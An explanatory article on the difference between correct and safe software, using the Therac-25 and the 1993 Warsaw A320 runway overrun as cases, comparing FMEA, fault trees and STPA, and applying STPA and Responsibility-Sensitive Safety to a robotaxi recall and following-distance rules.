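# Software correctness and software safety: writing specifications that anticipate failure and degrade gracefully

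## What correct, reliable and safe software mean

Engineers want software that controls physical equipment, such as an airliner's brakes, a radiation machine or a driverless car, to be both correct and safe. A program is correct when it behaves as its specification requires. It is safe when it does not contribute to unacceptable harm. A program can have one property without the other, although much engineering practice treats safety as a result of correctness. The two differ largely because of what specifications leave out. One airliner ran off the end of a runway, killing two people, while its software did what its designers had specified. A radiation machine with faulty software, on the other hand, treated patients without injuring any of them.

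A specification is a written statement of what software must do under stated assumptions about its environment. Correct software does what the specification requires in every case the specification covers. In a case the specification omits, the software can do anything and still be correct. Reliable software performs its function without failing for a given time under given conditions. Engineers usually express reliability as a number, such as one failure in a thousand years. Safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, including the program, the machine it controls and the people nearby, so a program on its own is neither safe nor unsafe.

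A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some plausible surroundings. An airliner leaving the runway at speed is in a hazardous state because, although everyone may walk away if the ground beyond is an open field, they may not if there is an embankment. A safety constraint is a requirement that forbids a hazard, while a functional requirement states the system's task. *Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986) notes that functional requirements tend to concentrate on what a system shall do, while safety requirements must also cover what it shall not do.

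### Specification, assumptions and requirement

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has a compact way of showing where correctness and safety come apart. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). In Zave's own summary, requirements are about the environment and nothing else. The framework has three kinds of statement:

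- The requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the world.
- The specification, S, is what the program must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of inputs it can read and outputs it can set.
- The assumptions, W, are what the engineers take to be true of the world around the program.

If the program meets its specification S and the world meets the assumptions W, then the requirements R hold, written S, W ⊢ R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls a worked instance of the formula a "satisfaction argument" and adds that the statements must be consistent with each other. This condition is needed because contradictory assumptions imply anything, including that the system is safe.

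His running example is an electronic handbrake. The top-level requirement is that the brake comes off when, and only when, the driver wants to drive away. No sensor can detect what the driver wants, but the software can read engine speed, so the specification is to release the brake when, and only when, the engine-speed input rises. Four assumptions must hold for this specification to satisfy the requirement.

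1. The input goes up exactly when the engine speeds up.
2. The engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator.
3. Someone presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to leave.
4. The brake physically lets go exactly when the software commands it.

Substituting each into the next gives the requirement, and the deduction is valid. But on a hot day, the engine speeds up to run the air conditioning, and the brake releases with nobody's foot on the pedal. The program has still met its specification. Van Lamsweerde suggests either making the software ignore increases in engine speed caused by the air conditioning, or fitting a button instead of inferring what the driver wants.

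So there are three places where an argument of this form can let harm through. The program may fail S, which is the ordinary bug. W may be false, as on the hot day. Or R may be the wrong thing to want. Suppose the brake really does come off exactly when the driver wants to leave, but on a steep hill, before the engine has taken up the load, and the car rolls backwards. Every statement in the argument is true and the car still hits whatever is behind it. (The deduction itself can also have a hole in it, but usually that turns out to be an assumption nobody wrote down.)

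Whether a fault is in W or R depends on how people state the problem. If the engineers had taken "the brake comes off when the engine speeds up" as their requirement, that requirement would have been met on the hot day, and the fault would be in R. Neither kind of fault can be found by examining the program alone. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) divides the checking into verification and validation. Verification covers whether the program meets S, and whether S and W together yield R. With precise enough statements, a computer could in principle check both. Validation covers whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the world. It remains subjective, because two competent people can disagree about whether an assumption is true.

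### Faulty software, with injuries and without

Software is both correct and safe on nearly every flight. The Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993 had made about 6,700 earlier flights, and nothing in the investigation suggests that its braking software caused trouble on any of them.

Two radiation therapy machines built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had related software faults, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The Therac-20 and the later Therac-25 both treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. The Therac-20's hardware could run without its computer, which was added for convenience. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from firing in a dangerous arrangement. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware safeguards, as Leveson and Turner (1993) recount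 in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. AECL also reused old routines, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained some Therac-20 code.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines massively overdosed six patients. Only eleven of the machines had been installed. The danger came from combining two kinds of treatment in one machine. According to Feitelson's lecture *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, electron treatment uses a weak beam spread out by magnets, while X-ray treatment uses a far more intense one. The X-ray beam is meant to strike a target, which turns the electrons into X-rays before they reach the patient. According to the Wikipedia article *Therac-25*, an operator who selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within eight seconds could leave the beam at X-ray strength with no target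 in place. The underlying fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program access the same data in a particular order. Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-25's tasks shared variables with no real synchronisation, and that testing and setting a variable were separate steps, so another task could run between them.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis included hardware failures but left out residual programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. In February 1986 the company wrote to a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that the overdose it suspected was impossible, and less than a month later the next patient was hurt in Texas.

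After the Therac-25 accidents, users learned that the Therac-20 had related faults. Nobody had noticed them because the machine's hardware interlocks had prevented injuries. The Therac-20's software was incorrect but harmless, while the Therac-25's was incorrect and unsafe. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) uses this example to argue that software safety always depends on context, because the flaws that killed people in the Therac-25 were not dangerous with the Therac-20's hardware.

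Strictly, a program can only be incorrect relative to a specification, and a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration complained of an apparent lack of documentation on the Therac-25's software specifications. Calling the software "incorrect" is therefore slightly imprecise, but no plausible specification would have allowed an X-ray-strength beam with no target. The more fundamental omission was in the requirements, because nobody had required that no single software error could overdose a patient.

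In an early classification, published in a 1986 report, Leveson divided the states a program can reach into correct, incorrect but safe, and incorrect and unsafe, which left no place for a correct program that does harm. She assumed "by definition" that correct states are safe, since designers do not intend accidents. This simplification was meant to make proofs manageable. In the same report, she named poor design foresight and specification errors as the greatest cause of software safety problems. A case of a correct program doing harm occurred in 1993.

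### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, came in to land at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. The figures here come from the Polish investigation. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* presents its findings with Peter Ladkin's notes for lay readers.

An airliner has three ways to slow down on a runway. Wheel brakes are one. Reverse thrust redirects the engines' thrust forwards. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Reverse thrust and ground spoilers are dangerous in flight, so the A320's software kept both locked until it had evidence that the aircraft was on the ground:

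- Ground spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at the equivalent of more than 72 knots (133 km/h).
- Reverse thrust could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Wheel speed was no substitute.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition that depended on wheel speed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers or the reversers.

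Pilots of earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground, so the crew followed the airline's procedure and flew faster than normal to keep some speed in reserve. They also continued the approach with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. At a height of 50 feet, the A320's airspeed was nearly 159 knots, when about 130 would have been normal for its weight, and its ground speed was 172 knots. The pilot held the right wing low to counter a crosswind, so the right main landing gear touched down first.

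| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew set reverse thrust to full |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main gear touches; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reverse thrust reaches full power |
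| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | End of runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The aircraft rolled along the runway for nine seconds and 755 metres before the software could detect that it was on the ground, mostly because the wings were still producing lift. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at 149 knots, the airspeed when the nose came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6. Even a perfectly level landing would not have compressed both at that speed, and Leyman estimated the delay in that case at about four seconds. In the actual landing the right wing was low, so one leg took most of the weight on the wheels.

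The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels were spinning fast enough, but the left wheels were off the runway for much of that time, and the right ones were probably aquaplaning, riding on a film of water instead of gripping the surface and spinning up. The bump from the right leg had given the crew the false impression that both legs were down. After that first contact, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, found that they did not work and asked his colleague to help. When everything did deploy, the 1,275 metres of flooded runway left were too short to stop in. The training captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

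Warsaw has since become the standard textbook example of a false assumption. By the investigators' description, the A320's reversers depended on compressed shock absorbers, whether or not the wheels were turning, so the assumption that mattered most was that both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway. Easterbrook's version is slightly wrong. Its requirement is that reverse thrust is available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway, its specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels send pulses, and the assumption that fails is "wheels are turning if and only if aircraft is moving on the runway". Van Lamsweerde gives the same account but cautions that the accident *might* have resulted from this.

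That "if and only if" contains two assumptions, which protect against different accidents. The first is that if the shock absorbers are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground. As long as this holds, reverse thrust can't deploy in mid-air, and it held at Warsaw. The second is that if the aircraft is on the ground, its shock absorbers are compressed. Stopping in time depends on this assumption, which was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. An engineer thinking only about deployment in flight could have checked the specification very carefully and had no reason to examine the second assumption.

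The investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the braking design as something that affected the crew's actions. Leyman, who according to the University of Bielefeld had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, built a model of the landing and removed the contributing factors from it. Without the delay in braking, the aircraft would have stopped in about 2,745 metres. Without aquaplaning, which would also have ended the delay, it would have needed about 2,350 metres, and with airspeed and tailwind inside the airline's own limits, about 2,225. Any of these would have kept it on the runway. He concluded that it was not useful to isolate a single cause, which seems right given those figures. The specification still deserves some of the blame, because by his reckoning the logic worked at up to 23 knots above normal approach speed and the airline's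 manual allowed 20, a thin margin in gusty wind.

### Why reliability is a different property

The braking logic at Warsaw applied its conditions as designed, so a reliability engineer counting software failures would have recorded none. Leveson gives a historical explanation for why people confuse reliability with safety. Engineers could once test electromechanical equipment almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before it entered service. After that, failures came from parts wearing out at random, so a low failure rate was a reasonable measure of safety. Software does not wear out, but if its design is wrong for some situation, it is wrong every time that situation arises. A failure rate measured in other situations doesn't show whether the software is safe in that one.

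Reliability and safety can also conflict. A radiation machine that cuts the beam at every doubtful reading will interrupt many treatments that were going well. It is less reliable, measured by the number of treatments completed, but its patients are safer. The A320's designers made a similar trade-off when they added a lock to stop the thrust reversers from deploying in the air, which made the reversers less dependable as brakes.

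Leveson's shorter statements tend to omit the limits of this opposition between reliability and safety. An aircraft in flight has no harmless state it can switch to, so the safety of its flight controls depends mostly on their continuing to work, and making them more reliable also makes them safer. The distinction matters most where a system can stop without doing harm, or where every component works and the harm comes from how they interact.

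Leveson goes further and argues that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. She uses this claim to argue against relying on tests and proofs. She bases it on thirty years of taking part in investigations and reading accident reports, but gives no tally. The Therac-25 accidents only partly fit the claim, because they involved coding errors as well as a missing requirement. The Warsaw accident fits it well, as does the 1996 loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software had been safe on Ariane 4.

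### "Safety" in logic and safety in the world

Computer scientists who prove things about programs use "safety" in a technical sense. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens in any run of the program. If a run violates it, the violation has occurred by some definite point. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later.

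Safety and liveness properties are both statements about a mathematical model, and the "bad thing" is whatever somebody wrote down. "Reverse thrust never deploys unless both main shock absorbers are compressed" is a safety property, and the A320 satisfied it throughout the landing, which ended with the aircraft hitting an embankment. "If the crew select reverse thrust on landing, it eventually deploys" is a liveness property, which the A320 also satisfied, because reverse thrust deployed eight seconds after the crew moved the levers. The passengers needed braking within a second or two of touchdown. A requirement with a deadline like that is a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite event. But this one mentions touchdown, which the software could not observe directly, so a proof about the program would still have relied on an assumption about shock absorbers.

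Another problem with safety properties is that a program that does nothing satisfies many of them. For example, a car that never leaves its garage never runs a red light. But vehicles have to get somewhere, and doing nothing in traffic has its own consequences.

### Terms for vehicles without drivers

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its developers designed it to work. In the notation above, this domain is a large part of W that the developers have written down. A robotaxi company might restrict its cars to driving below a certain speed on mapped city streets and keep them out of snow. Its argument for safety then covers only those conditions.

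Snow that starts mid-trip or a failed sensor can leave an automated driving system unable to continue its normal task. What the system does then is called the fallback. It usually aims to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when a trip cannot or should not continue. It is easy to specify that the vehicle must stop, but a car stopped in a fast lane or on a level crossing is still in danger.

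## Turning possible harms into requirements

The requirement that nobody be hurt concerns events outside a car's software, and the software can't check it directly. If a sensor detects an injury, the requirement has already been broken. Engineers therefore work backwards from harms to the hazards that lead to them, and then to conditions the software can measure and commands it can give or withhold.

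### Four stages, and a rule for failing brakes

Muehlhauser, in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, interviewed a computer scientist who has worked with NASA and the European Space Agency on software that adapts to its own faults. Vassev gave four stages for deriving safety requirements:

1. Identify the hazards.
2. Analyse their causes, meaning every sequence or combination of events that leads from a safe state to an accident.
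3. Identify the capabilities the system needs in order to do its job and remain safe.
4. Derive requirements that either prevent the hazards or reduce the harm from the accidents.

The third stage is easy to skip because it can cost money. A car whose only means of stopping has failed can't meet a requirement to stop before reaching a pedestrian. Somebody has to notice that the car needs a second means of stopping and fit one.

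Muehlhauser asked what engineers could formalise for a self-driving car that should never injure a pedestrian, since that requirement seemed far too hard to formalise directly. Vassev suggested listing the critical situations near pedestrians, describing each as a combination of states of the car and its surroundings, and specifying how the car should behave in each. If everything works and the car is passing a school, it slows to 20 mph. In snow or poor visibility near pedestrians, it drives slowly with its lights and wipers on. If the brakes are malfunctioning and the car is approaching pedestrians, it turns off its engine.

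The last rule is easy to formalise, with two conditions and one action, and an engineer could plausibly prove that a program obeys it. Whether it protects the pedestrian is a question of mechanics. Turning off the engine removes the force that pushes the car forwards, but the car keeps the speed it already has. Suppose it is coasting out of gear on level ground at 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, and that rolling resistance and air slow it by about 0.15 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

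8.9² / (2 × 0.15) ≈ 264 metres

The car takes about a minute to coast to a stop. Good brakes on a dry road would stop it in about 6 metres. On a downhill slope steeper than about 1.5 per cent, the coasting car speeds up. If the gearbox still connects the engine to the wheels, the engine's drag shortens the stopping distance, but by far too little to avoid hitting someone a few car lengths ahead.

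The rule can also make things worse. In many petrol cars the engine supplies the vacuum that boosts the brakes, and in older ones it also drives the power steering pump. With the engine off, weak brakes lose their boost after a few presses, and the steering gets heavy just when steering around somebody matters most. An electric car has no engine, so a programmer would have to decide what the rule means for one. Switching off the drive motor would also disable regenerative braking, which slows the car by using the motor as a generator and may be the best brake left. Cutting the electrical supply could also disable the steering, sensors and computer.

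The rule also takes effect only near pedestrians, so it allows a car that loses its brakes on an empty road to continue at full speed until pedestrians are nearby.

Under a better requirement, a car that loses braking anywhere would stop driving its wheels, slow down by every means it still has, keep power for steering and sensing, and steer away from people. This is only a sketch, but it depends on capabilities that someone has to build into the car beforehand. Vassev offered his rule as an illustration in conversation, after saying that complete safety is impossible, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished design. The rule is a useful example because proving that the program meets its specification would not reveal the mistake. In the notation of the previous section, the program meets S, but the requirement R fails because W contains an unwritten and false assumption that a car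 with its engine off soon stops.

### Three ways of looking for causes

Vassev's second stage is the hardest to do thoroughly. Engineers have several methods for it, and three common ones tend to produce different results because they start from different points.

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst lists every way it could fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. A brake-pressure sensor, for example, might give no reading, stick at one value or read too high. If it reads too high, the software treats weak brakes as good ones and the car approaches a crossing too fast. Many teams score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

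Fault tree analysis goes in the other direction. The analyst picks one unwanted event, such as "the car cannot slow down", and asks what could bring it about, then what could bring *that* about, joining the causes with AND and OR. Suppose a car has a main brake and a backup, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in a given hour, and a power supply that both depend on, with a 10⁻⁶ chance. (These figures are invented.) The car cannot slow down if the supply fails OR both brakes fail, so if the three failures are independent, the probability is roughly

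10⁻⁶ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴) = 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸

Nearly all the risk comes from the power supply. An analyst who left it out of the fault tree would have reported 10⁻⁸, a hundred times too low, even with correct arithmetic. The fault tree behind AECL's estimate of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25 similarly left out programming errors.

In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson writes that most such probabilistic assessments include only random hardware failures and assume that the failures are independent. She adds that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system with an assessment showing that the accident could not or would not occur. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because accident reports leave out systems that were correctly assessed and never had an accident, but her first point doesn't depend on those reports.

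Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with losses and hazards and then looks for the commands that could lead to them. It treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, sends commands to actuators that act on a physical process, and sensors send back measurements. The controller cannot know the state of the process directly, so it relies on an estimate of that state, called a process model. According to the column, unsafe control most often comes from a wrong process model. Even when every component is working, a pilot who thinks the aircraft is not stalled doesn't make the escape manoeuvre, and a driver who hasn't seen a pedestrian doesn't brake.

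For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller gives the command when it should not.
- The controller withholds it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

The analyst then looks for reasons why a controller might do each of these things, including false beliefs, missing feedback and conflicting instructions from someone else. At Warsaw, the command "deploy the reversers" was withheld. An analyst filling in the "withheld" entry for that command would have had to consider an aircraft on the runway with its shock absorbers not yet compressed. The same exercise reveals a problem with Vassev's rule. One of its commands is "turn off the engine", which is obviously unsafe in a moving car that still needs its steering.

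| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of parts and the ways each can fail | A table of effects, often ranked | Harm from several failures together, or from none |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Combinations of causes, sometimes with a probability | Unwanted events nobody chose as a starting point |
| STPA | Losses, hazards and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe commands, their causes and constraints on them | Controllers and commands absent from the diagram |

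The three methods overlap more in practice than they do in a table. A fault tree can include "software wrongly concludes that the aircraft is airborne", and a careful FMEA can list an undamaged sensor that gives misleading readings. But neither method requires the analyst to consider these cases, whereas they come up routinely in STPA. None of the three protects against an analyst's ignorance of how the world works.

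Carmakers also need to decide which hazards to deal with first. Under the automotive functional safety standard ISO 26262, they carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, then turn the results into broad safety goals and more detailed requirements. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Lindland, 2023) uses US crash records to rank hazards. Six kinds of pre-crash situation account for 80 per cent of deaths, and the deadliest, at 2.31 deaths per billion miles, is running off the edge of the road with no attempt to avoid it. This is a sensible place to start, but crash records mostly describe human drivers. An automated driving system may have hazards that hardly appear in them, such as losing track of the fact that a police officer stopped it ten seconds ago.

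### How well the methods compare

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. They compared how effectively and efficiently the methods identified software safety requirements, and how applicable, understandable and easy to use the methods were. STPA covered more distinct software safety requirements than the other two, but took longer for analysts with little or no experience.

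This is decent evidence that STPA prompts beginners to write more requirements about software, as one would expect from a method built around commands. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting systems would be safer. The study had only twenty-one students, and experienced analysts may already know how to extend an FMEA to cover software. The more serious problem is that counting requirements doesn't measure their importance. Ten extra requirements might include one that prevents a fatal accident, or they might all repeat that the train doors should stay shut.

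A blind comparison would test this more directly. The organisers would choose a system that had had an accident, give its design to teams of analysts who didn't know about the accident, and see which teams listed the cause. They would also have to count false alarms, because a team that lists every possible cause will include the right one. The same test would suit language models, which can easily generate long lists of unsafe commands. But the accident would have to be absent from the model's training data, which rules out Warsaw and the Therac-25.

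### A robotaxi and a police officer

On 19 November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the second recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, "but the officer was then temporarily obstructed". Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, and summarises the fault as cars that "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals".

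The officer's directions, the obstruction, the collision and the update are reported facts. The STPA below is inferred from them, as are details such as a bus hiding the officer and a green traffic light.

**Losses.** An STPA starts with what nobody is willing to accept. Here there are three losses:

- L1: Someone dies or is injured.
- L2: The collision damages vehicles or other property.
- L3: The car delays police, firefighters or an ambulance.

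**Hazards.** The next step is to find states of the car that could lead to these losses and that its designers can do something about. Two are enough for this example:

- H1: The car is in, or entering, a part of the junction that the officer has given to somebody else. This can lead to L1 and L2.
- H2: The car is standing where it blocks the junction or an emergency route. This can lead to L3, and to L1 if the ambulance has a patient in it.

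Reducing the risk of H1 can increase the risk of H2, and vice versa. For example, a car that never enters a junction while an officer is present avoids H1 but quickly causes H2.

The driving system controls the car through its motor, brakes and steering, and gets information from sensors such as cameras. The officer controls the driving system and the human drivers through hand signals, and watches whether they obey. The traffic light also gives instructions, which the officer overrides. The officer has a process model too. An officer who holds up a hand and sees the car stop will reasonably assume that it will stay stopped, and will then turn to wave the cross traffic through.

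**Unsafe commands.** Two of the driving system's commands matter here, "enter the junction" and "hold at the stop line". Each can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the command goes wrong | "Enter the junction" | "Hold at the stop line" |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The officer is holding this lane back (H1) | The officer is waving this lane through to clear a route (H2) |
| Withheld | The officer wants the car out of an ambulance's way (H2) | The officer raises a hand and the car keeps going (H1) |
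| Too early or too late | The car sets off before the cross traffic has stopped (H1) | The car brakes late and stops beyond the line (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car gives up halfway across (H1, H2) | The car moves off before the officer releases it (H1) |

Some entries overlap. For example, a car that stops holding too soon also enters when it should not. The repetition does no harm, because an analyst who misses the problem under one entry has another chance to find it.

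Rivers's summary points to the bottom right-hand entry, a hold that ended too soon. The Reuters wording also fits another sequence, in which the officer waved the car into the junction, disappeared behind another vehicle and then gave a stop signal that the car didn't detect. The rest of the example uses the first reading because it has more support.

Suppose the officer stops the car and a bus then passes between them. The cameras correctly detect a green light and no officer. Suppose also that the software's rule is to obey an officer when one is present and otherwise to obey the light. If "present" means "visible", the process model wrongly changes from "the officer controls this junction" to "the light controls this junction" when the bus blocks the view. The car then moves off into traffic that the officer has just released.

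On this account, no part failed. The cameras worked and the program followed its rule, so the car was correct in the sense used for the Warsaw case. An FMEA might still have caught the problem if the analyst had thought to list "loses track of a person" as a way for the perception software to fail. STPA has a modest advantage here because its table includes a space for a hold that ends too soon, which the analyst must fill in.

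The constraint has to cover the case where the car can't see an officer's signal, because that is where the trouble began. A first attempt might only forbid the car from entering the junction against a signal, which is correct but of little help.

A second attempt is that *once an officer has stopped the car, it must stay stopped until an officer releases it.* This deals with H1, but the officer might finish the job and drive away while the bus is still in the way. The car would then wait at a green light indefinitely, which is H2.

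So the constraint needs a second condition for ending the stop: *once an officer has stopped the car, it must stay stopped until an officer releases it or it has positive evidence that manual control has ended. Losing sight of the officer is not such evidence.* Seeing the officer walk to a patrol car and leave would count. If the car gets neither a release nor such evidence within a set time, it can call remote assistance, staff elsewhere who respond to its queries. But they rely on the same cameras, so the bus may block their view too.

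This instruction covers a car waiting at the stop line. A car that loses sight of the officer when it is already halfway across needs a different one, because stopping there creates both hazards. It should leave the junction if its path is clear, and otherwise wait where it obstructs as little as possible. One of Lindland's sample requirements is that an automated vehicle must never drive on a surface where the right of way is unknown. Applied literally, this would correctly keep a car at the stop line, but it would also wrongly stop one in the middle of the junction.

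A program can meet this constraint, unlike the requirement that nobody be hurt. The software has to store who is controlling the junction, the last instruction, and when the car last detected the person who gave it. Engineers can then test it by hiding an officer for two seconds, ten seconds or a minute, or by having a second officer take over behind the bus. Waymo's actual remedy may work quite differently. The company says publicly that the recall strengthens how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control, but that description doesn't state the rule the cars follow.

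A hold that ended too soon had already caused trouble for Waymo a year earlier. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The defect description also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. If those features prompted the cars to move, as the filing suggests, then a precaution against H2 produced H1. A team that analysed each precaution separately could easily have approved both. Putting the two commands in one table makes the conflict easier to see and requires somebody to write down which command takes priority.

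Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, also asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer, or if the police send it down a route that leads to a highway it isn't allowed to use. He expects companies to discover such problems on the road and fix them one recall at a time. That seems too pessimistic about these two questions, since an analyst could reach them from the first row of the table by asking when obeying a signal to enter would be unsafe. His case is stronger for situations that nobody thinks to put in the table. Impostors are also hard to handle even after an analyst has listed them. The car can check for a uniform or a reflective vest, but construction workers wear vests too, and a prankster may as well. At some point the specification has to assume that a person who looks entitled to direct traffic really is.

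## Stating assumptions and what happens when they fail

Many specifications don't define what the software must do when an assumption fails. They have the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", where a guarantee is something the software must ensure, such as staying out of a junction that an officer has closed. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so once an assumption fails, any behaviour satisfies the specification. For example, suppose a self-driving car's specification assumes that anyone directing traffic is an officer, but the person waving the car through is a prankster in a reflective vest. The car could stop, carry on or drive into the cross traffic, and it would still be correct according to the specification.

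Engineers rarely intend this. They usually mean that they can't promise anything outside the assumptions, which is reasonable, but they still expect the software to do something sensible. Often it does, but no test or proof based on such a specification can distinguish a sensible response from a terrible one. The problem is worse when a tool builds the controller automatically, because the tool works only from the formula, whereas a programmer would also apply common sense.

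Read literally, a plain "if … then" also covers the whole run, so a program that breaks a guarantee at noon still satisfies the specification if an assumption fails at 12:05. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses a stricter reading. At each step, the controller must obey its safety rules as long as the environment has obeyed its own up to then. A later failure no longer excuses an earlier violation, but after the first broken assumption the controller is as free as it was under the literal reading.

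### A following distance and a wall

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars with unusually explicit assumptions. The three developed RSS at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, as long as other drivers stay within reasonable limits. They aren't meant to keep the car out of every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it.

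The simplest rule is for one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case it covers, the lead car brakes hard while the following car is still accelerating. The following car takes some time to react and then brakes more gently than the lead car. The safe gap is the distance the following car needs to stop, minus the distance the lead car needs:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

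- v is the following car's speed and u is the lead car's.
- ρ is the following car's reaction time.
- a is the most it accelerates during that time.
- b is the least it brakes afterwards.
- B is the most the lead car brakes.

If d comes out negative, the safe gap is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 and B is 8. Then

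d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

When the gap falls below d, the following car may use up its reaction time but must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off. The proof that it never hits the lead car uses induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either restores it or stops the car before contact, so each new stretch of driving begins safely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that if the lead car brakes harder than B, the proof fails and there may be an accident.

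Now suppose the lead car hits a wall and stops at once. The following car covers 10.25 metres while reacting, which leaves it 30.1 metres from the wreck at 21 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², as the basic rule allows, its speed on impact is

√(21² − 2 × 4 × 30.1) ≈ 14 m/s

or about 51 km/h. The formula had subtracted 25 metres for the lead car's braking, and the wall took those metres away.

If the following car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 27.6 metres and stops about 2.6 metres behind the lead car. So the engineers could add a clause requiring the car to brake at 8 m/s² if the lead car slows down faster than assumed. The car has to recognise the situation quickly, because if it begins by braking at 4 m/s², it has a quarter of a second to switch to 8 before a collision becomes unavoidable.

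RSS already has a more general clause of this kind. When another car behaves improperly, a car must take evasive action if it can avoid the collision without breaking its duties to anyone else. In the wall example, that means braking at up to 8 m/s², or swerving if the next lane is free. The restriction is meant to keep a car from causing one accident while avoiding another. Extra duties can also contradict existing ones. For example, if RSS required a car to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

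The RSS clause is also incomplete, because it applies only if some manoeuvre would avoid the crash. Hard braking was enough in the example because the normal rule assumed that the following car would use only half its braking ability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that engineers can set b higher for a robotic car, since it can brake better than a typical human driver. With b at 6 m/s², the safe gap shrinks to 22 metres. If the lead car then hits a wall, the following car hits it at 17.3 m/s when braking at 6, and at 15.9 m/s when braking at 8. If the following car can't swerve either, the clause doesn't apply, and the car may go on braking at 6. A better clause would require the car to brake as hard as it can, whether or not that prevents the collision.

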